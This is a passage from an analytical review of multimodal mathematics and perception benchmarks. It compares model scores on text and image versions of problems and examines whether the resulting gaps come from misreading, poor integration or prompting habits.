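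A figure could show a chain of three right triangles in which the hypotenuse of one is a leg of the next. The first has legs 9 and 12, and the drawing gives 20 and 60 as the other legs of the second and third. To find the last hypotenuse, the solver computes √(9² + 12²) = 15, √(15² + 20²) = 25 and √(25² + 60²) = 65. If the lengths appear only in the drawing, every additional triangle adds a step of reasoning and another number to read.

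### Several pictures in one question

Most of the items discussed so far have a single picture. Three benchmarks, each built differently, use about four pictures per question.

- Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency*, made VCBench from Chinese textbooks for the first six school years. They kept problems with at least two pictures, up to 18, and a single clear answer. The problems cover clocks, directions, shapes, patterns and similar topics, and need little mathematical knowledge.
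- Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VisioMath*, took multiple-choice problems from Chinese high school and college entrance exams. Every answer option is a diagram, and the diagrams often differ only slightly. A problem might ask which of four nearly identical curves is the graph of a given function. About half of the questions also have a figure in the question itself.
- Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *GSM8K-V*, turned the word problems of GSM8K, a well-known text benchmark of grade-school maths, into sequences of generated images.

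| | VCBench | VisioMath | GSM8K-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,720 | 1,800 | 1,319 |
| Pictures | 6,697 | 8,070 | 5,343 |
| People | 93.3% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Best model tested | 49.8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 80.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 46.0% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 29.8% | 25.6% | close to 0 |

The best scores on the three benchmarks come from models of different ages, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest. GPT-4o was tested on all three and scored lowest on GSM8K-V, but that benchmark requires a numerical answer, while the other two are multiple choice and easier to guess. After a correction for guessing, GPT-4o's scores are about 15% on VCBench, 27% on VisioMath and 30% on GSM8K-V.

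Questions that test careful observation heavily influence the VCBench average because, judging by the scores, they appear to make up about 45% of the benchmark (about 774 items). Gemini 2.0 Flash got 35.5% of them right, not far above the 29.4% expected from guessing, while people got 93.6%. The model scored about 61% on the remaining items.

Difficulty labels can also mislead, as in VCBench, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 55.1% of the "hard" items right and 25.9% of the "easy" ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the easy questions depend on spotting patterns, which models do badly. The labels may instead be reversed. VCBench gives each item a difficulty coefficient between 0 and 1 and counts values above 0.75 as hard. In educational testing, such a coefficient often means the share of pupils who answer correctly, so a value near 1 marks an easy question.

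### What goes wrong with several pictures

A model can fail a question with four pictures because it misreads one, loses track of an earlier one, or applies the right fact to the wrong picture. The overall score doesn't distinguish these causes, but some experiments help by changing how the pictures are presented while keeping the problem the same.

Wang and colleagues merged the text and all the pictures of each VCBench question into one image. Most models improved, including Qwen-VL-Max (from 47.0% to 57.0%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 49.8% to 53.9%), and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 29.2% to 51.1%). The merged layout shows which picture belongs to which part of the question, so the gains suggest that models had trouble linking separate pictures to the text.

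Training also affects the result. LLaVA-Interleave-7B, built for questions with several images, fell from 35.5% to 29.2% when the pictures were merged. Even the best merged score, 57.0%, is 36 points below people's. For Qwen-VL-Max, merging closed about a fifth of its gap with people. Perception probably explains much of the rest, since Wang and colleagues found that visual misreadings were the most common error in every model whose failures they classified.

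Li and colleagues tested the link between pictures and labels more directly. The text of a normal VisioMath prompt labels the last four pictures as options A, B, C and D, in that order. They changed the text to label the same pictures, in the same order, as options B, C, D and A. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped from 80.9% to 72.2%. The diagrams and the maths were the same, so the loss must come from integrating the pictures with their labels.

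Gemini has less trouble with ordinary questions than the size of the drop suggests, because the altered prompt uses an unusual order. When Li and colleagues instead attached the correct label to each picture, Gemini gained only 0.9 points, so it loses little from having to link pictures with letters under normal conditions. The older QwenVL-plus gained 9.8 points, from 32.9% to 42.7%, which shows that linking them was a large part of that model's problem.

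They also asked whether near-identical options are harder to tell apart. A neural network, f, turned each picture x into a vector, and the similarity of a question Q was the lowest cosine similarity between any two of its pictures:

Sim(Q) = min cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)), over all pairs i ≠ j.

A value near 1 means that even the least similar pair looks alike. Li and colleagues divided the items into four equal groups by this measure:

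| | Least similar quarter | Most similar quarter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.7% | 89.0% | 6.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 76.9% | 9.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 45.1% | 20.7 points |

The quarters contain different problems, so this comparison doesn't hold the maths fixed. Human scores show that people also find the questions with similar options somewhat harder. Gemini's drop is only 2.6 points larger than the human drop, but GPT-4.1's is 14 points larger, so near-identical pictures probably cause GPT-4.1 extra trouble.

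The same caution applies to questions that include a figure of their own, because they are different problems from those without one. ByteDance's Seed1.6-Thinking scored 85.7% on questions without a figure and 58.0% on questions with one, while people scored 92.3% and 89.7%. People found the two sets almost equally hard, so the additional picture probably accounts for much of the model's drop.

### Word problems told in pictures

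GSM8K-V comes closest to changing only the picture, because every item has a text original. In one original, Violetta has $20 and needs five crayons at $2 each. In the visual version, the solver has to count the crayons, read the price from a sign and infer the purchase from the sequence of scenes.

To make the items, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 break each word problem into facts, spread them over several scenes and write a description of each scene. An image model then drew the scenes, and people confirmed in two rounds of checks that the facts were visible. The last scene contains only the question. The images also include irrelevant objects and related distractions, so solving the visual version takes some filtering that the text version does not.

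The loss is very large. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.7% on the text and 59.1% on the pictures, and GPT-5 scored 95.0% and 30.1%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to visual understanding, since the arithmetic is the same. Their own tests with other kinds of input suggest that this is only part of the explanation:

| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 94.9% |
| Written descriptions of the scenes | 55.1% |
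| Images and the text extracted from them | 33.1% |
| Images | 29.6% |
| Only the text extracted from the images | 12.0% |

GPT-4o lost 40 points when given descriptions instead of the original problem, and another 26 when given the images. If the descriptions are the ones used to draw the scenes, as the researchers' discussion implies, the larger loss happened before the model had to look at anything. A description can list a girl, five crayons and a price sign without stating that she buys the crayons, so the model has to work out what the scene means. That is closer to integration and reasoning than to perception. People managed this from the pictures 91% of the time.

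Yuan and colleagues classified Gemini 3 Pro's errors, using another model for the first round of labelling. They attributed 53.2% to missed implications such as actions and changes between scenes, 42.8% to misread objects, numbers or text, and 4.0% to mathematical mistakes.

Merging the scenes into one image did not help, although it had on VCBench. GPT-4o scored 27.5% with a merged image and 29.6% with separate ones, so separate pictures were not its main problem. Shuffling the scenes lowered its score from 25.1% to 11.4% on 219 items whose story depends on the order. The model therefore uses the order, but the drop isn't evidence that it combines the scenes poorly, because shuffling removes information that a person would need too.

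Drawing style made little difference to GPT-4o, which scored between 27% and 30% on cartoon-like, anime-like and realistic versions of the scenes. These scores are consistent with samples of only about 100 to 120 items, so the test could have missed a difference of several points.

The benchmark also gave an unexpected result for models trained on visual maths. Five research groups had trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further to improve its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues compared the five resulting models with the original on four benchmarks:

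| | MathVista | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | GSM8K-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.2% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 15.2% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 74.9% | 54.2% | 32.3% | 14.6% |
| Average change, all five models | +3.1 | +3.9 | +3.4 | −0.4 |

VL-Rethinker-7B gained about 7 points or more on each of the other benchmarks but nothing on GSM8K-V. Yuan and colleagues conclude that GSM8K-V measures a different ability. The first section's formula gives a simpler explanation for part of the result. The original model solved 78.3% of the word problems from the text but 15.2% from the pictures. Since the model has almost no chance of guessing a number, p·r = 0.152. With r at about 0.78, p, the chance of extracting the problem from the pictures, is only about 0.19.

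Better reasoning can't add much to the score when p is that low. If training raised r by a tenth, the relative gain on MathVista, the GSM8K-V score would rise by 1.5 points, less than the 1.9-point margin of error for 1,319 items. A relative gain of more than a quarter, as on MATH-Vision, would add about 4 points and should have been detectable. The result is therefore consistent with training that improved reasoning on familiar kinds of problems and left the reading of everyday scenes unchanged.

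## The same content as text and as an image

Comparisons between problems with figures and different problems without them can give opposite results. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 30 points lower on the Kangaroo items with figures than on those without. In *MathNet* (2026), a benchmark with 5,500 test problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the problems with figures and 76.7% on the others.

A cleaner test is to give the model the same problem as typed text and as an image, then compare the scores. The maths is identical, so any difference comes from how the model handles the two kinds of input. Some testers add a third version with both.

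The comparison is fairest when the image is a picture of the printed problem, because both versions then contain the same words. A drawing is harder to match in text, because a written description also hints at which facts matter, as in MathVerse's versions. Most of the tests in this section use pictures of text, so they measure how well models use words and formulas in an image and give less evidence about how well they use diagrams.

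### Points and percentages

Researchers call the loss of accuracy the modality gap. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, also define a relative gap, which is the loss as a share of the text score:

gap = A(text) − A(image)

relative gap = [A(text) − A(image)] / A(text)

Here A is the model's accuracy on each version. *VisTIRA* (Khaki, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took about 5,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of text maths problems, and used a language model to convert each one into typesetting code, which was then turned into a picture of the printed problem. GPT-5 solved 79.9% of the problems as text and 73.9% as pictures, a gap of 6.0 points and a relative gap of 6.0/79.9, or 7.5%.

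Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, scored 64.2% on text and 58.8% on images. It lost fewer points than GPT-5 (5.4) but a larger share of its text score (8.4%). Khaki and colleagues conclude that the gap is more pronounced in smaller models, but here that is true only of the relative gap.

They also tested two small next-generation models on 814 of the problems. Qwen3-VL-2B had a gap of 2.2 points and Qwen3-VL-4B a gap of 1.1, or about 18 and 9 problems. These gaps don't show that the models handle images better than GPT-5, because the smaller set was probably easier or marked differently. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 86.5% on the typed problems, more than GPT-5 scored on the full set.

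Poor image quality had little effect on scores. When Khaki and colleagues added blur, noise, paper tint and a slight tilt to the images, GPT-5's score fell by 1.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose by 0.5.

### Text and image together

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote each problem in *CrossMath* in three formats, as text only, as an image only, and as both together. Annotators checked that the formats contained the same information. The benchmark also has four picture styles, including one without borders and one with a different font and colours, so testers can see whether a result depends on how the picture looks.

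The combined format shows whether an image interferes with a problem the model could solve from the text. A model that ignored the image would score the same as on text alone, and one that used it to check its reading might score higher. According to *A failure of Imagination*, which discusses the experiment, the Qwen models did best on the text-only versions. Adding the redundant image didn't help them and seems to have lowered their scores.

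An experiment in *VisTIRA* suggests that this depends on how good the text is. Khaki and colleagues used optical character recognition (OCR) software to transcribe the text in their images. GPT-5 scored 77.5% on the transcripts alone and 76.4% when it also had the image. Adding the image raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 58.8% to 63.9%, almost its score on the original text. The smaller model probably had more trouble with mistakes in the transcripts and used the image to work around them.

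### Gaps in different kinds of test

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions from four general benchmarks. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and few are maths problems. Each question appears once as typed text and once as an image of that text. About a thousand also come with a picture, such as a photograph or diagram, which is the same in both versions.

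| Model | Typed question | Question as image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 points |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 points |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 points |

Larger models and models that do better on text do not always have a smaller gap. The 7-billion-parameter MiMo model has almost none, while the largest open model in the table has the biggest. Among the models that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the gap averaged 15.2 points on questions without a picture and 10.5 points on questions with one. They suggest that a picture gives the model some context for working out words it has misread.

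Hua and colleagues started with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and replaced words that can be drawn, such as "aces" or "gas tank", with generated pictures. Their benchmark has 1,516 questions with about 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models they tested scored lower with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average. The drop ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, an older open model.

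Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Their relative gap was also smaller, so the difference isn't only due to better text scores. But many reasoning models are newer and may also have better vision encoders. Comparing versions of the same model partly avoids this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B had clearly smaller gaps (10.9 and 12.4 points) than the ordinary versions.

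Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step raised scores on both versions of the questions but did not consistently narrow the gap between them. The gap grew by about 3 points for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B and shrank by about as much for the 8B model. The benefit therefore seems to come from training.

Some of the TokenSwap gap arises because the pictures can be ambiguous. Two people who were asked to identify the replaced words from the pictures, apparently by choosing among four options, got 92% and 89% right. At 90% accuracy, a person would identify every picture correctly in only about 62% of questions with 4.6 pictures. The effect on scores is smaller than this suggests, because not every picture matters to the answer and Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could still solve from captions of the pictures.

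The size of the gap also depended on the model used for this filtering. Rebuilding the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filter raised the gap from 4.2 to 7.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash and from 5.7 to 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking of the nine retested models stayed the same, so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for measuring the exact size of the gap.

Some of the latest models still struggle when pictures replace words. *CREATE* (2026) uses puzzles in which the solver has to find a word that connects three others, such as "river" for "bed", "bank" and "mouth". When the three words were shown as pictures, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 32.5% of the puzzles and the next best model solved 12.5%. When the words were typed, the best model solved 90%. These are not maths problems, and a solver who mistakes a picture of a river bank for a beach is unlikely to find the link.

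### Misreading, or failing to use what was read

One explanation for the gap is that the model misreads the image, for example by taking a 13 for an 18. Another is that it reads the problem correctly, but the image does not trigger the reasoning that the same words would trigger as text. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) call this a reasoning-access gap. It is similar to a failure of integration.

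They separated the two by adding a step. The model first transcribes the image, and then solves the problem from its own transcript, without the image. If misreading causes the gap, the errors will carry over into the transcript, and the score will stay low. If the model scores as well on its transcript as on the original text, and better than on the image, it was able to read the problem. The gap splits into two parts:

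A(text) − A(image) = [A(text) − A(transcript)] + [A(transcript) − A(image)]

The first bracket is the loss from reading and the second is the loss that remains when the model can read the problem. Lau and colleagues used MATH-500, a set of 500 text maths problems, printed in black on white:

| Model | Original text | Own transcript | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
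| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 4.6 points lower on the images than on the original text. Errors in reading the images don't explain this gap, since the model scored 0.9 points higher on its own transcripts than on the original text, and 5.5 points higher on the transcripts than on the images. The other three models show the same pattern. Changing the images to a square format made the gaps larger, while scores on the transcripts stayed within about 3 points of the text scores.

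Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the problem correctly in 133 of the 144 cases (92%) where it answered wrongly from the image. This is weaker evidence than it seems that something other than misreading causes the gap between image and text accuracy, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and would have got about 122 wrong from typed text anyway. Only the other 22 or so errors make up the gap.

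In the same experiment, the model transcribed 16 problems incorrectly and answered 11 of them wrong. At its error rate on typed text, it would have missed about 4 of those 16, so misreading may account for about 7 of the 22 extra errors. The remaining 15 or so came from problems it had transcribed correctly.

But a correct transcript only shows that the model can read the problem when reading is its whole task. It may read less carefully when it also has to solve the problem. The experiment rules out the vision encoder losing the words, but the model may still have misread them when it answered incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain from transcribing homework photos before solving them could likewise come from more careful reading or from reasoning better over text.

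### When other software does the reading

Khaki and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ran similar tests but used separate OCR software instead of the model's own transcript. In *VisTIRA*, GPT-5 scored 79.9% on the original text, 77.5% on the OCR text and 73.9% on the image. Transcription therefore accounted for 2.4 points of the 6.0-point drop, and the other 3.6 points were the gap between the OCR text and the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.8% on both the OCR text and the image.

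This version of the test can't show whether a model misread the image or made poor use of what it read. If the model does better on OCR text than on the image, the OCR software may be better at reading than the model is. Only a transcript made by the model itself avoids this problem.

On VISTA-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% on typed text, 52.3% on images of the same content, and 56.0% on text extracted from the images by the best of three OCR systems. With the weakest OCR system it scored only 33.2%, far below its score on the images. The 3.1-point gap between typed text and the best OCR text must come from differences between the two texts, such as damaged formulas or lost layout, because the model received text in both cases. Liu and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that models treat text and pictures of text differently, beyond errors of recognition.

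### Newer models and the top of the scale

Lau and colleagues also tested three models from 2026 on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

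The average gap is 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond, and Lau and colleagues describe it as particularly pronounced on the harder test. However, scores on MATH-500 are so close to 100% that there is little room for a large gap, and a gap of 2 or 3 points can mean that a model makes nearly twice as many mistakes. All three models' error rates grew by a larger proportion on MATH-500 than on GPQA Diamond. Gemma 4's rose from 3.3% to 6.0% on MATH-500, an increase of about 80%, and from 23.9% to 34.0% on GPQA Diamond, an increase of about 40%. The relative gap does not correct for this, because it divides by the share of right answers.

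The table does not include scores on the models' own transcripts, so it doesn't show whether misreading caused these gaps.

### Shorter answers to images

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found a much larger gap on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of the problems as typed text and 30.7% as images. When it transcribed each image and then solved the problem from its transcript, it scored 94.8%, so it could read and solve most of the problems but usually failed to do both in one pass.

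The length of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers suggests why. It wrote 617 characters on average when the problem was typed and 32 when the problem was an image. The shorter answers had no room for working, so the model was mostly guessing the result in one step.

The explanation changed between versions of the paper. The first version argued that images impair reading but leave reasoning intact, as the title suggests. Among more than 4,000 classified errors, calculation and format errors were about 1.5 times as common with images as with text, while knowledge and reasoning errors hardly changed. That version took the calculation errors as a sign of poor reading and mentioned the short answers as a problem in some models.

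The later version classifies 5,245 errors and finds a similar pattern: calculation errors make up 16.7% of errors on images and 11.1% on text. It now attributes the calculation errors to missing steps, since a model that doesn't write out its working can't notice a slip. It concludes that models are reluctant to reason about images, and that this reluctance explains more of the gap than any inability to read them. The transcript results support the new explanation.

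The error counts support it less well because they are reported as shares of all errors. If a model makes twice as many errors on images and the same share of them are reasoning errors, it also makes twice as many reasoning errors. Both versions claim that images leave a model's logic intact, but an unchanged share of reasoning errors doesn't show that.

### Why the same model can have a gap of 5 points or 63

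When problems were shown as images instead of text, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on GSM8K but fewer than 5 on the harder problems of MATH-500. The difference probably comes from the prompts. Lau and colleagues included a typed instruction to reason with every problem, while Sun and colleagues' main test used images with no typed text.

Other results in *Reading, Not Thinking* also suggest that the prompt matters a great deal. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems when the image contained everything, but only 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the problem alone was in the image. The model must have been able to read the problem, because it had read the same words in the other format. Some models failed even on typed text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5% on typed problems, but 78.3% on the text version of the same benchmark in the GSM8K-V study. In such cases, the test measures the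 model's habit of answering briefly more than the effect of using images.

The gap between a model's text and image scores on one benchmark is a poor guide to its gap on others. GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower with images than with text on VISTA-Bench, but slightly higher with images on GSM8K (96.5% versus 95.8%).

Short answers don't explain the whole gap, though. Lau and colleagues report that the gap they found persisted when they checked for the effect of response length, and also under other prompts and settings. A gap of a few points therefore seems to remain even when a model writes out its reasoning for an image.

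### Fonts and page layouts

The appearance of the text can change the result as much as the choice of model. The first version of *Reading, Not Thinking* reported that changing the font could move a model's accuracy by up to 47 points, and the later version lowers that maximum to 38. On VISTA-Bench, GLM-4.1V-9B, a small reasoning model, had a gap between text and image of 3.1 points overall, 7.7 with very small type and 9.2 with a font that imitates handwriting. The gap almost disappeared with larger type or standard fonts. Each of the two models that Liu and colleagues compared performed similarly across ordinary fonts, so unusual fonts probably cause the extreme cases.

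These effects are a reason for caution about small gaps, since a tester can widen or close them by choosing a different font. They also show that misreading matters when the print is hard to read, even if it matters little with clean black text on white.

Models can do better with images of real documents than with their text. Sun and colleagues asked models questions about research papers, giving them each paper as either extracted text or page images. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text and 77.3% with the images. The researchers suggest that models see many such pages in training and few synthetic images of plain text. But on questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% with text to 71.7% with page images, so familiar layouts don't always help.

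In TokenSwap, the accuracy gap between text and images became much smaller when Hua and colleagues replaced the generated pictures with images of the printed words. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point. Most of the loss therefore came from difficulty recognising what the pictures showed. A drawing of a triangle probably falls between printed words and generated pictures, because its labels are easy to read but the model still has to recognise the relations.

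### Closing the gap by training

If a model can already read a problem and solve it, training should be able to close the gap between its accuracy on text and on images without teaching it new maths. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's own correct solutions to GSM8K problems given as text, then trained it to write the same solutions when given the problems as images. They changed only the language model, not the vision encoder. Accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to the 94.1% the model reached on text after the same training.

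Since the encoder did not change, its output must already have contained what the model needed to solve the problems. Training only the encoder also raised the score, to 85.3%, so this experiment doesn't show that one part of the model was at fault. It does show that most of the 63-point gap came from a habit that training could change. Training on all of the model's solutions, including the wrong ones, still raised the score to 91.3%.

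TIGER, a training method from Lau and colleagues, targets the same weakness. It gives the model each maths problem as typed text and as an image, and keeps the problems the model solves only from the text. The model then practises on the images of those problems, with a reward for correct answers. The training images show only printed text, but the researchers also report better scores on benchmarks with real diagrams, including MathVerse.

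The training data contained no diagrams, so these gains can't come from practice with them. The models may have learned to apply their existing reasoning to images. Better reading of printed labels and questions could also explain part of the improvement on MathVerse, where the hardest version prints the whole question inside the image.

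## Tests that measure each skill separately

Comparing a model's scores on text and image versions of a problem shows how much worse it does with images, but often not whether it misread the image or failed to use what it read. Some researchers have therefore built separate tests of perception and reasoning.

Tests of perception alone use questions about facts shown in the picture, which take no mathematics to answer. For the triangle in the first section, one such question is "Which side has length 13, AB or AC?" Tests of reasoning alone give the model the picture's facts in words.

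Neither test isolates one skill completely. The question about the 13 indicates what to look for, which the original item does not. With the list of facts, the model does not have to pick them out of a drawing.

### Four tests from one list of facts

Chung and colleagues, whose definitions of the three skills appear in the first section, built a benchmark called MathLens from 926 textbook geometry problems. An older collection, FormalGeo-7K, had already encoded the facts of each problem in a formal language. From each list of facts, programs produced four tests:

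- **A diagram with a question.** The program removes from the question any fact that the diagram shows, so the wording alone should not be enough to solve it.
- **A description with the same question.** A template turns each fact into a sentence, such as "Segment AB is equal in length to segment CD".
- **Perception questions.** Each problem has about seven, and each asks about one fact, for example which of two angles measures 50°.
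- **Integration.** This needs no questions of its own. It counts the problems that a model fails although it passes the other two tests.

The diagrams are new drawings. Each fact becomes an equation about the positions of the points. For "AB is perpendicular to BC", the product of the horizontal steps from B to A and from B to C, plus the product of the vertical steps, must equal zero. With B at (0, 0), A at (0, 5) and C at (12, 0), 0 × 12 + 5 × 0 = 0, so these points satisfy the equation. A solver looks for positions that satisfy all the equations, and a program draws the result. The researchers discarded unclear drawings by hand.

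### Two models with similar scores and different weaknesses

The table gives some of the scores that Chung and colleagues report. The last column shows each model's lowest and highest scores across ten types of perception question.

| Model | Description | New diagram | Perception questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9% | 33.2% | 49.0–86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.9% | 41.0% | 49.8–94.5% |
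| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.1% | 60.3–95.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 69.2% | 59.9% | 66.2–95.3% |
| o3 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 92.8–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning mode | 84.1% | 64.4% | 83.1–98.5% |

With diagrams, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 3 points higher than o3. The separate tests show that the two models had different strengths, which a single benchmark score would not have shown. Claude scored almost 10 points higher than o3 when the facts were given in words, while o3 did better on all ten types of perception question.

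The perception questions seem to offer only two options, which inflates the scores. A model that can read 90% of the facts and guesses the rest would score 95%. If its errors are independent, it would read all seven facts of a typical problem correctly only 48% of the time. This could explain how o3 did very well on the perception questions but still lost 13 points when it had to work from the diagram.

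A model can do better with a drawing than with a written description. GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, from which the Thinking version was trained, scored 40.0% with descriptions and 44.7% with diagrams. The descriptions are lists of template sentences, so the solver has to work out the shape of the figure, which the drawing shows directly.

### What different kinds of training improve

Several groups had trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, each with its own method and data. Some used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions, to either text problems or problems with pictures. Some used reinforcement learning on picture problems, either alone or after fine-tuning.

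| Training | Description | New diagram |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 38.9% | 33.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only (VL-Rethinker) | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| Picture examples (Vision-R1) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Picture examples, then reinforcement learning | 48.6% | 36.0% |
| Text examples (Revisual-R1) | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Text examples, then reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 45.8% |
| Text examples (OVR) | 66.2% | 38.7% |
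| Text examples, then reinforcement learning | 70.4% | 43.7% |

Text examples raised the models' scores by 23 and 27 points when they reasoned from descriptions, but by only about 6 when they worked from diagrams. The gap between the two formats grew from 6 points to more than 20. The models often could not apply the mathematics they had learned to diagrams.

Chung and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception when it follows training on text. This fits Revisual-R1, which gained 6.6 points with diagrams and 1.5 with descriptions during reinforcement learning. It fits OVR less well, because OVR gained 5.0 points with diagrams and 4.2 with descriptions.

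Text examples also improved some perception scores. For example, Revisual-R1's accuracy on angle values rose from 68.1% to 82.3%. The models may have learned to reconsider a first reading, as the first section described. A better reasoner can also rule out one of two options by working out that an angle could not have that value, so the perception questions also test some reasoning.

The untrained model already read length values and perpendicular marks better than any other type of fact, at 86.6% and 78.2%. Chung and colleagues describe both as still hard after training, but the lack of progress is partly because these scores had less room to improve.

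Picture examples lowered both scores, but longer and harder ones might have worked better. The Vision-R1 examples were easy and averaged about 820 tokens, while a comparable set of text examples averaged about 8,200.

The share of integration errors rose as the models improved, partly because of how the test counts them. Suppose a model fails both separate tests on 40 problems. After training, it passes both tests on 10 of those problems but still can't solve them from the diagram. Those 10 failures now count as integration errors, although the model has not become worse at integration.

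### Familiar and cluttered diagrams

MathLens has both a new drawing for each problem and the original textbook drawing, which a model may have seen in training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same on the original drawings (34.7%) as on the new ones (33.2%). Some stronger models dropped more on the new drawings, with o3 falling from 66.8% to 61.4% and the final version of Vision-R1 from 44.5% to 36.0%.

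Familiarity with the old drawings is one explanation, and a comparison with MATH-Vision offers some support. Across eight models, the rank correlation between MATH-Vision and MathLens scores was 0.81 with the original drawings and 0.67 with the new ones, but eight models are too few for that difference to be strong evidence. The new drawings may also be harder to read because their angles aren't always to scale. At least one shows an obtuse angle as acute, so a solver can't estimate it by eye.

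The researchers then changed the new diagrams in ways that left the answers the same. Rotating or mirroring a diagram while keeping its labels upright barely changed o3's score. Adding a few irrelevant triangles or quadrilaterals lowered it from 61.4% to 49.9%, and adding irrelevant lines lowered it to 51.9%. These additions test integration as well as perception, because a model has to decide which lines belong to the problem.

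### Ten basic visual capabilities

MathLens tests how well models read geometry figures. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *PerceptionBench* to cover visual perception in general. They examined leading models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks and looked for the earliest mistake in each failed answer. If a model assigns the label 13 to the wrong side of a triangle and then calculates correctly, the earliest mistake is one of perception.

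They sorted these mistakes into a tree. The ten capabilities in its perception branch are relations between objects, counting, attributes, depth, localisation, comparison, fine-grained recognition, use of context, reading text, and avoiding hallucination (reporting things the picture doesn't show). They then wrote 3,000 short-answer questions, each testing one capability and needing as little reasoning and outside knowledge as possible.

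None of the 16 leading models tested reached 60%. The table gives some of the scores on the official leaderboard in September 2026, as reproduced in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Counting | Comparison | Localisation | Hallucination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% | 59.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 59.1% | 70.3% | 41.7% | 58.5% |
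| Claude Fable 5 | 52.9% | 56.1% | 70.4% | 45.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9% | 61.7% | 52.7% | 40.6% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 58.8% | 38.7% | 47.2% |

Models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual skills. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are less than 3 points apart overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol is almost 10 points better at counting and 18 points worse on hallucination.

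PerceptionBench comes from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A developer that writes its own test decides which mistakes count and can train its models on similar questions. Kimi K3 came second, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but results from other groups' tests are a useful check.

Lin and colleagues chose the capabilities by looking at what models got wrong, so the 60% ceiling reflects how well models do on their known weaknesses and does not estimate how often they misread an ordinary picture.

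### The same capability on another test

In November 2026, ByteDance, another model developer, published *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark that tests newer models. The researchers collected 2,876 questions that people find easy. They kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly and nobody could answer it from the text alone. They then removed questions that were too easy for models.

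GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65.6%, followed by Qwen3.8-Max with 63.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads PerceptionBench, where it beats Kimi K2.6, an older open model, by a wide margin, but here it scored 37.2%, below Kimi K2.6's 42.2%.

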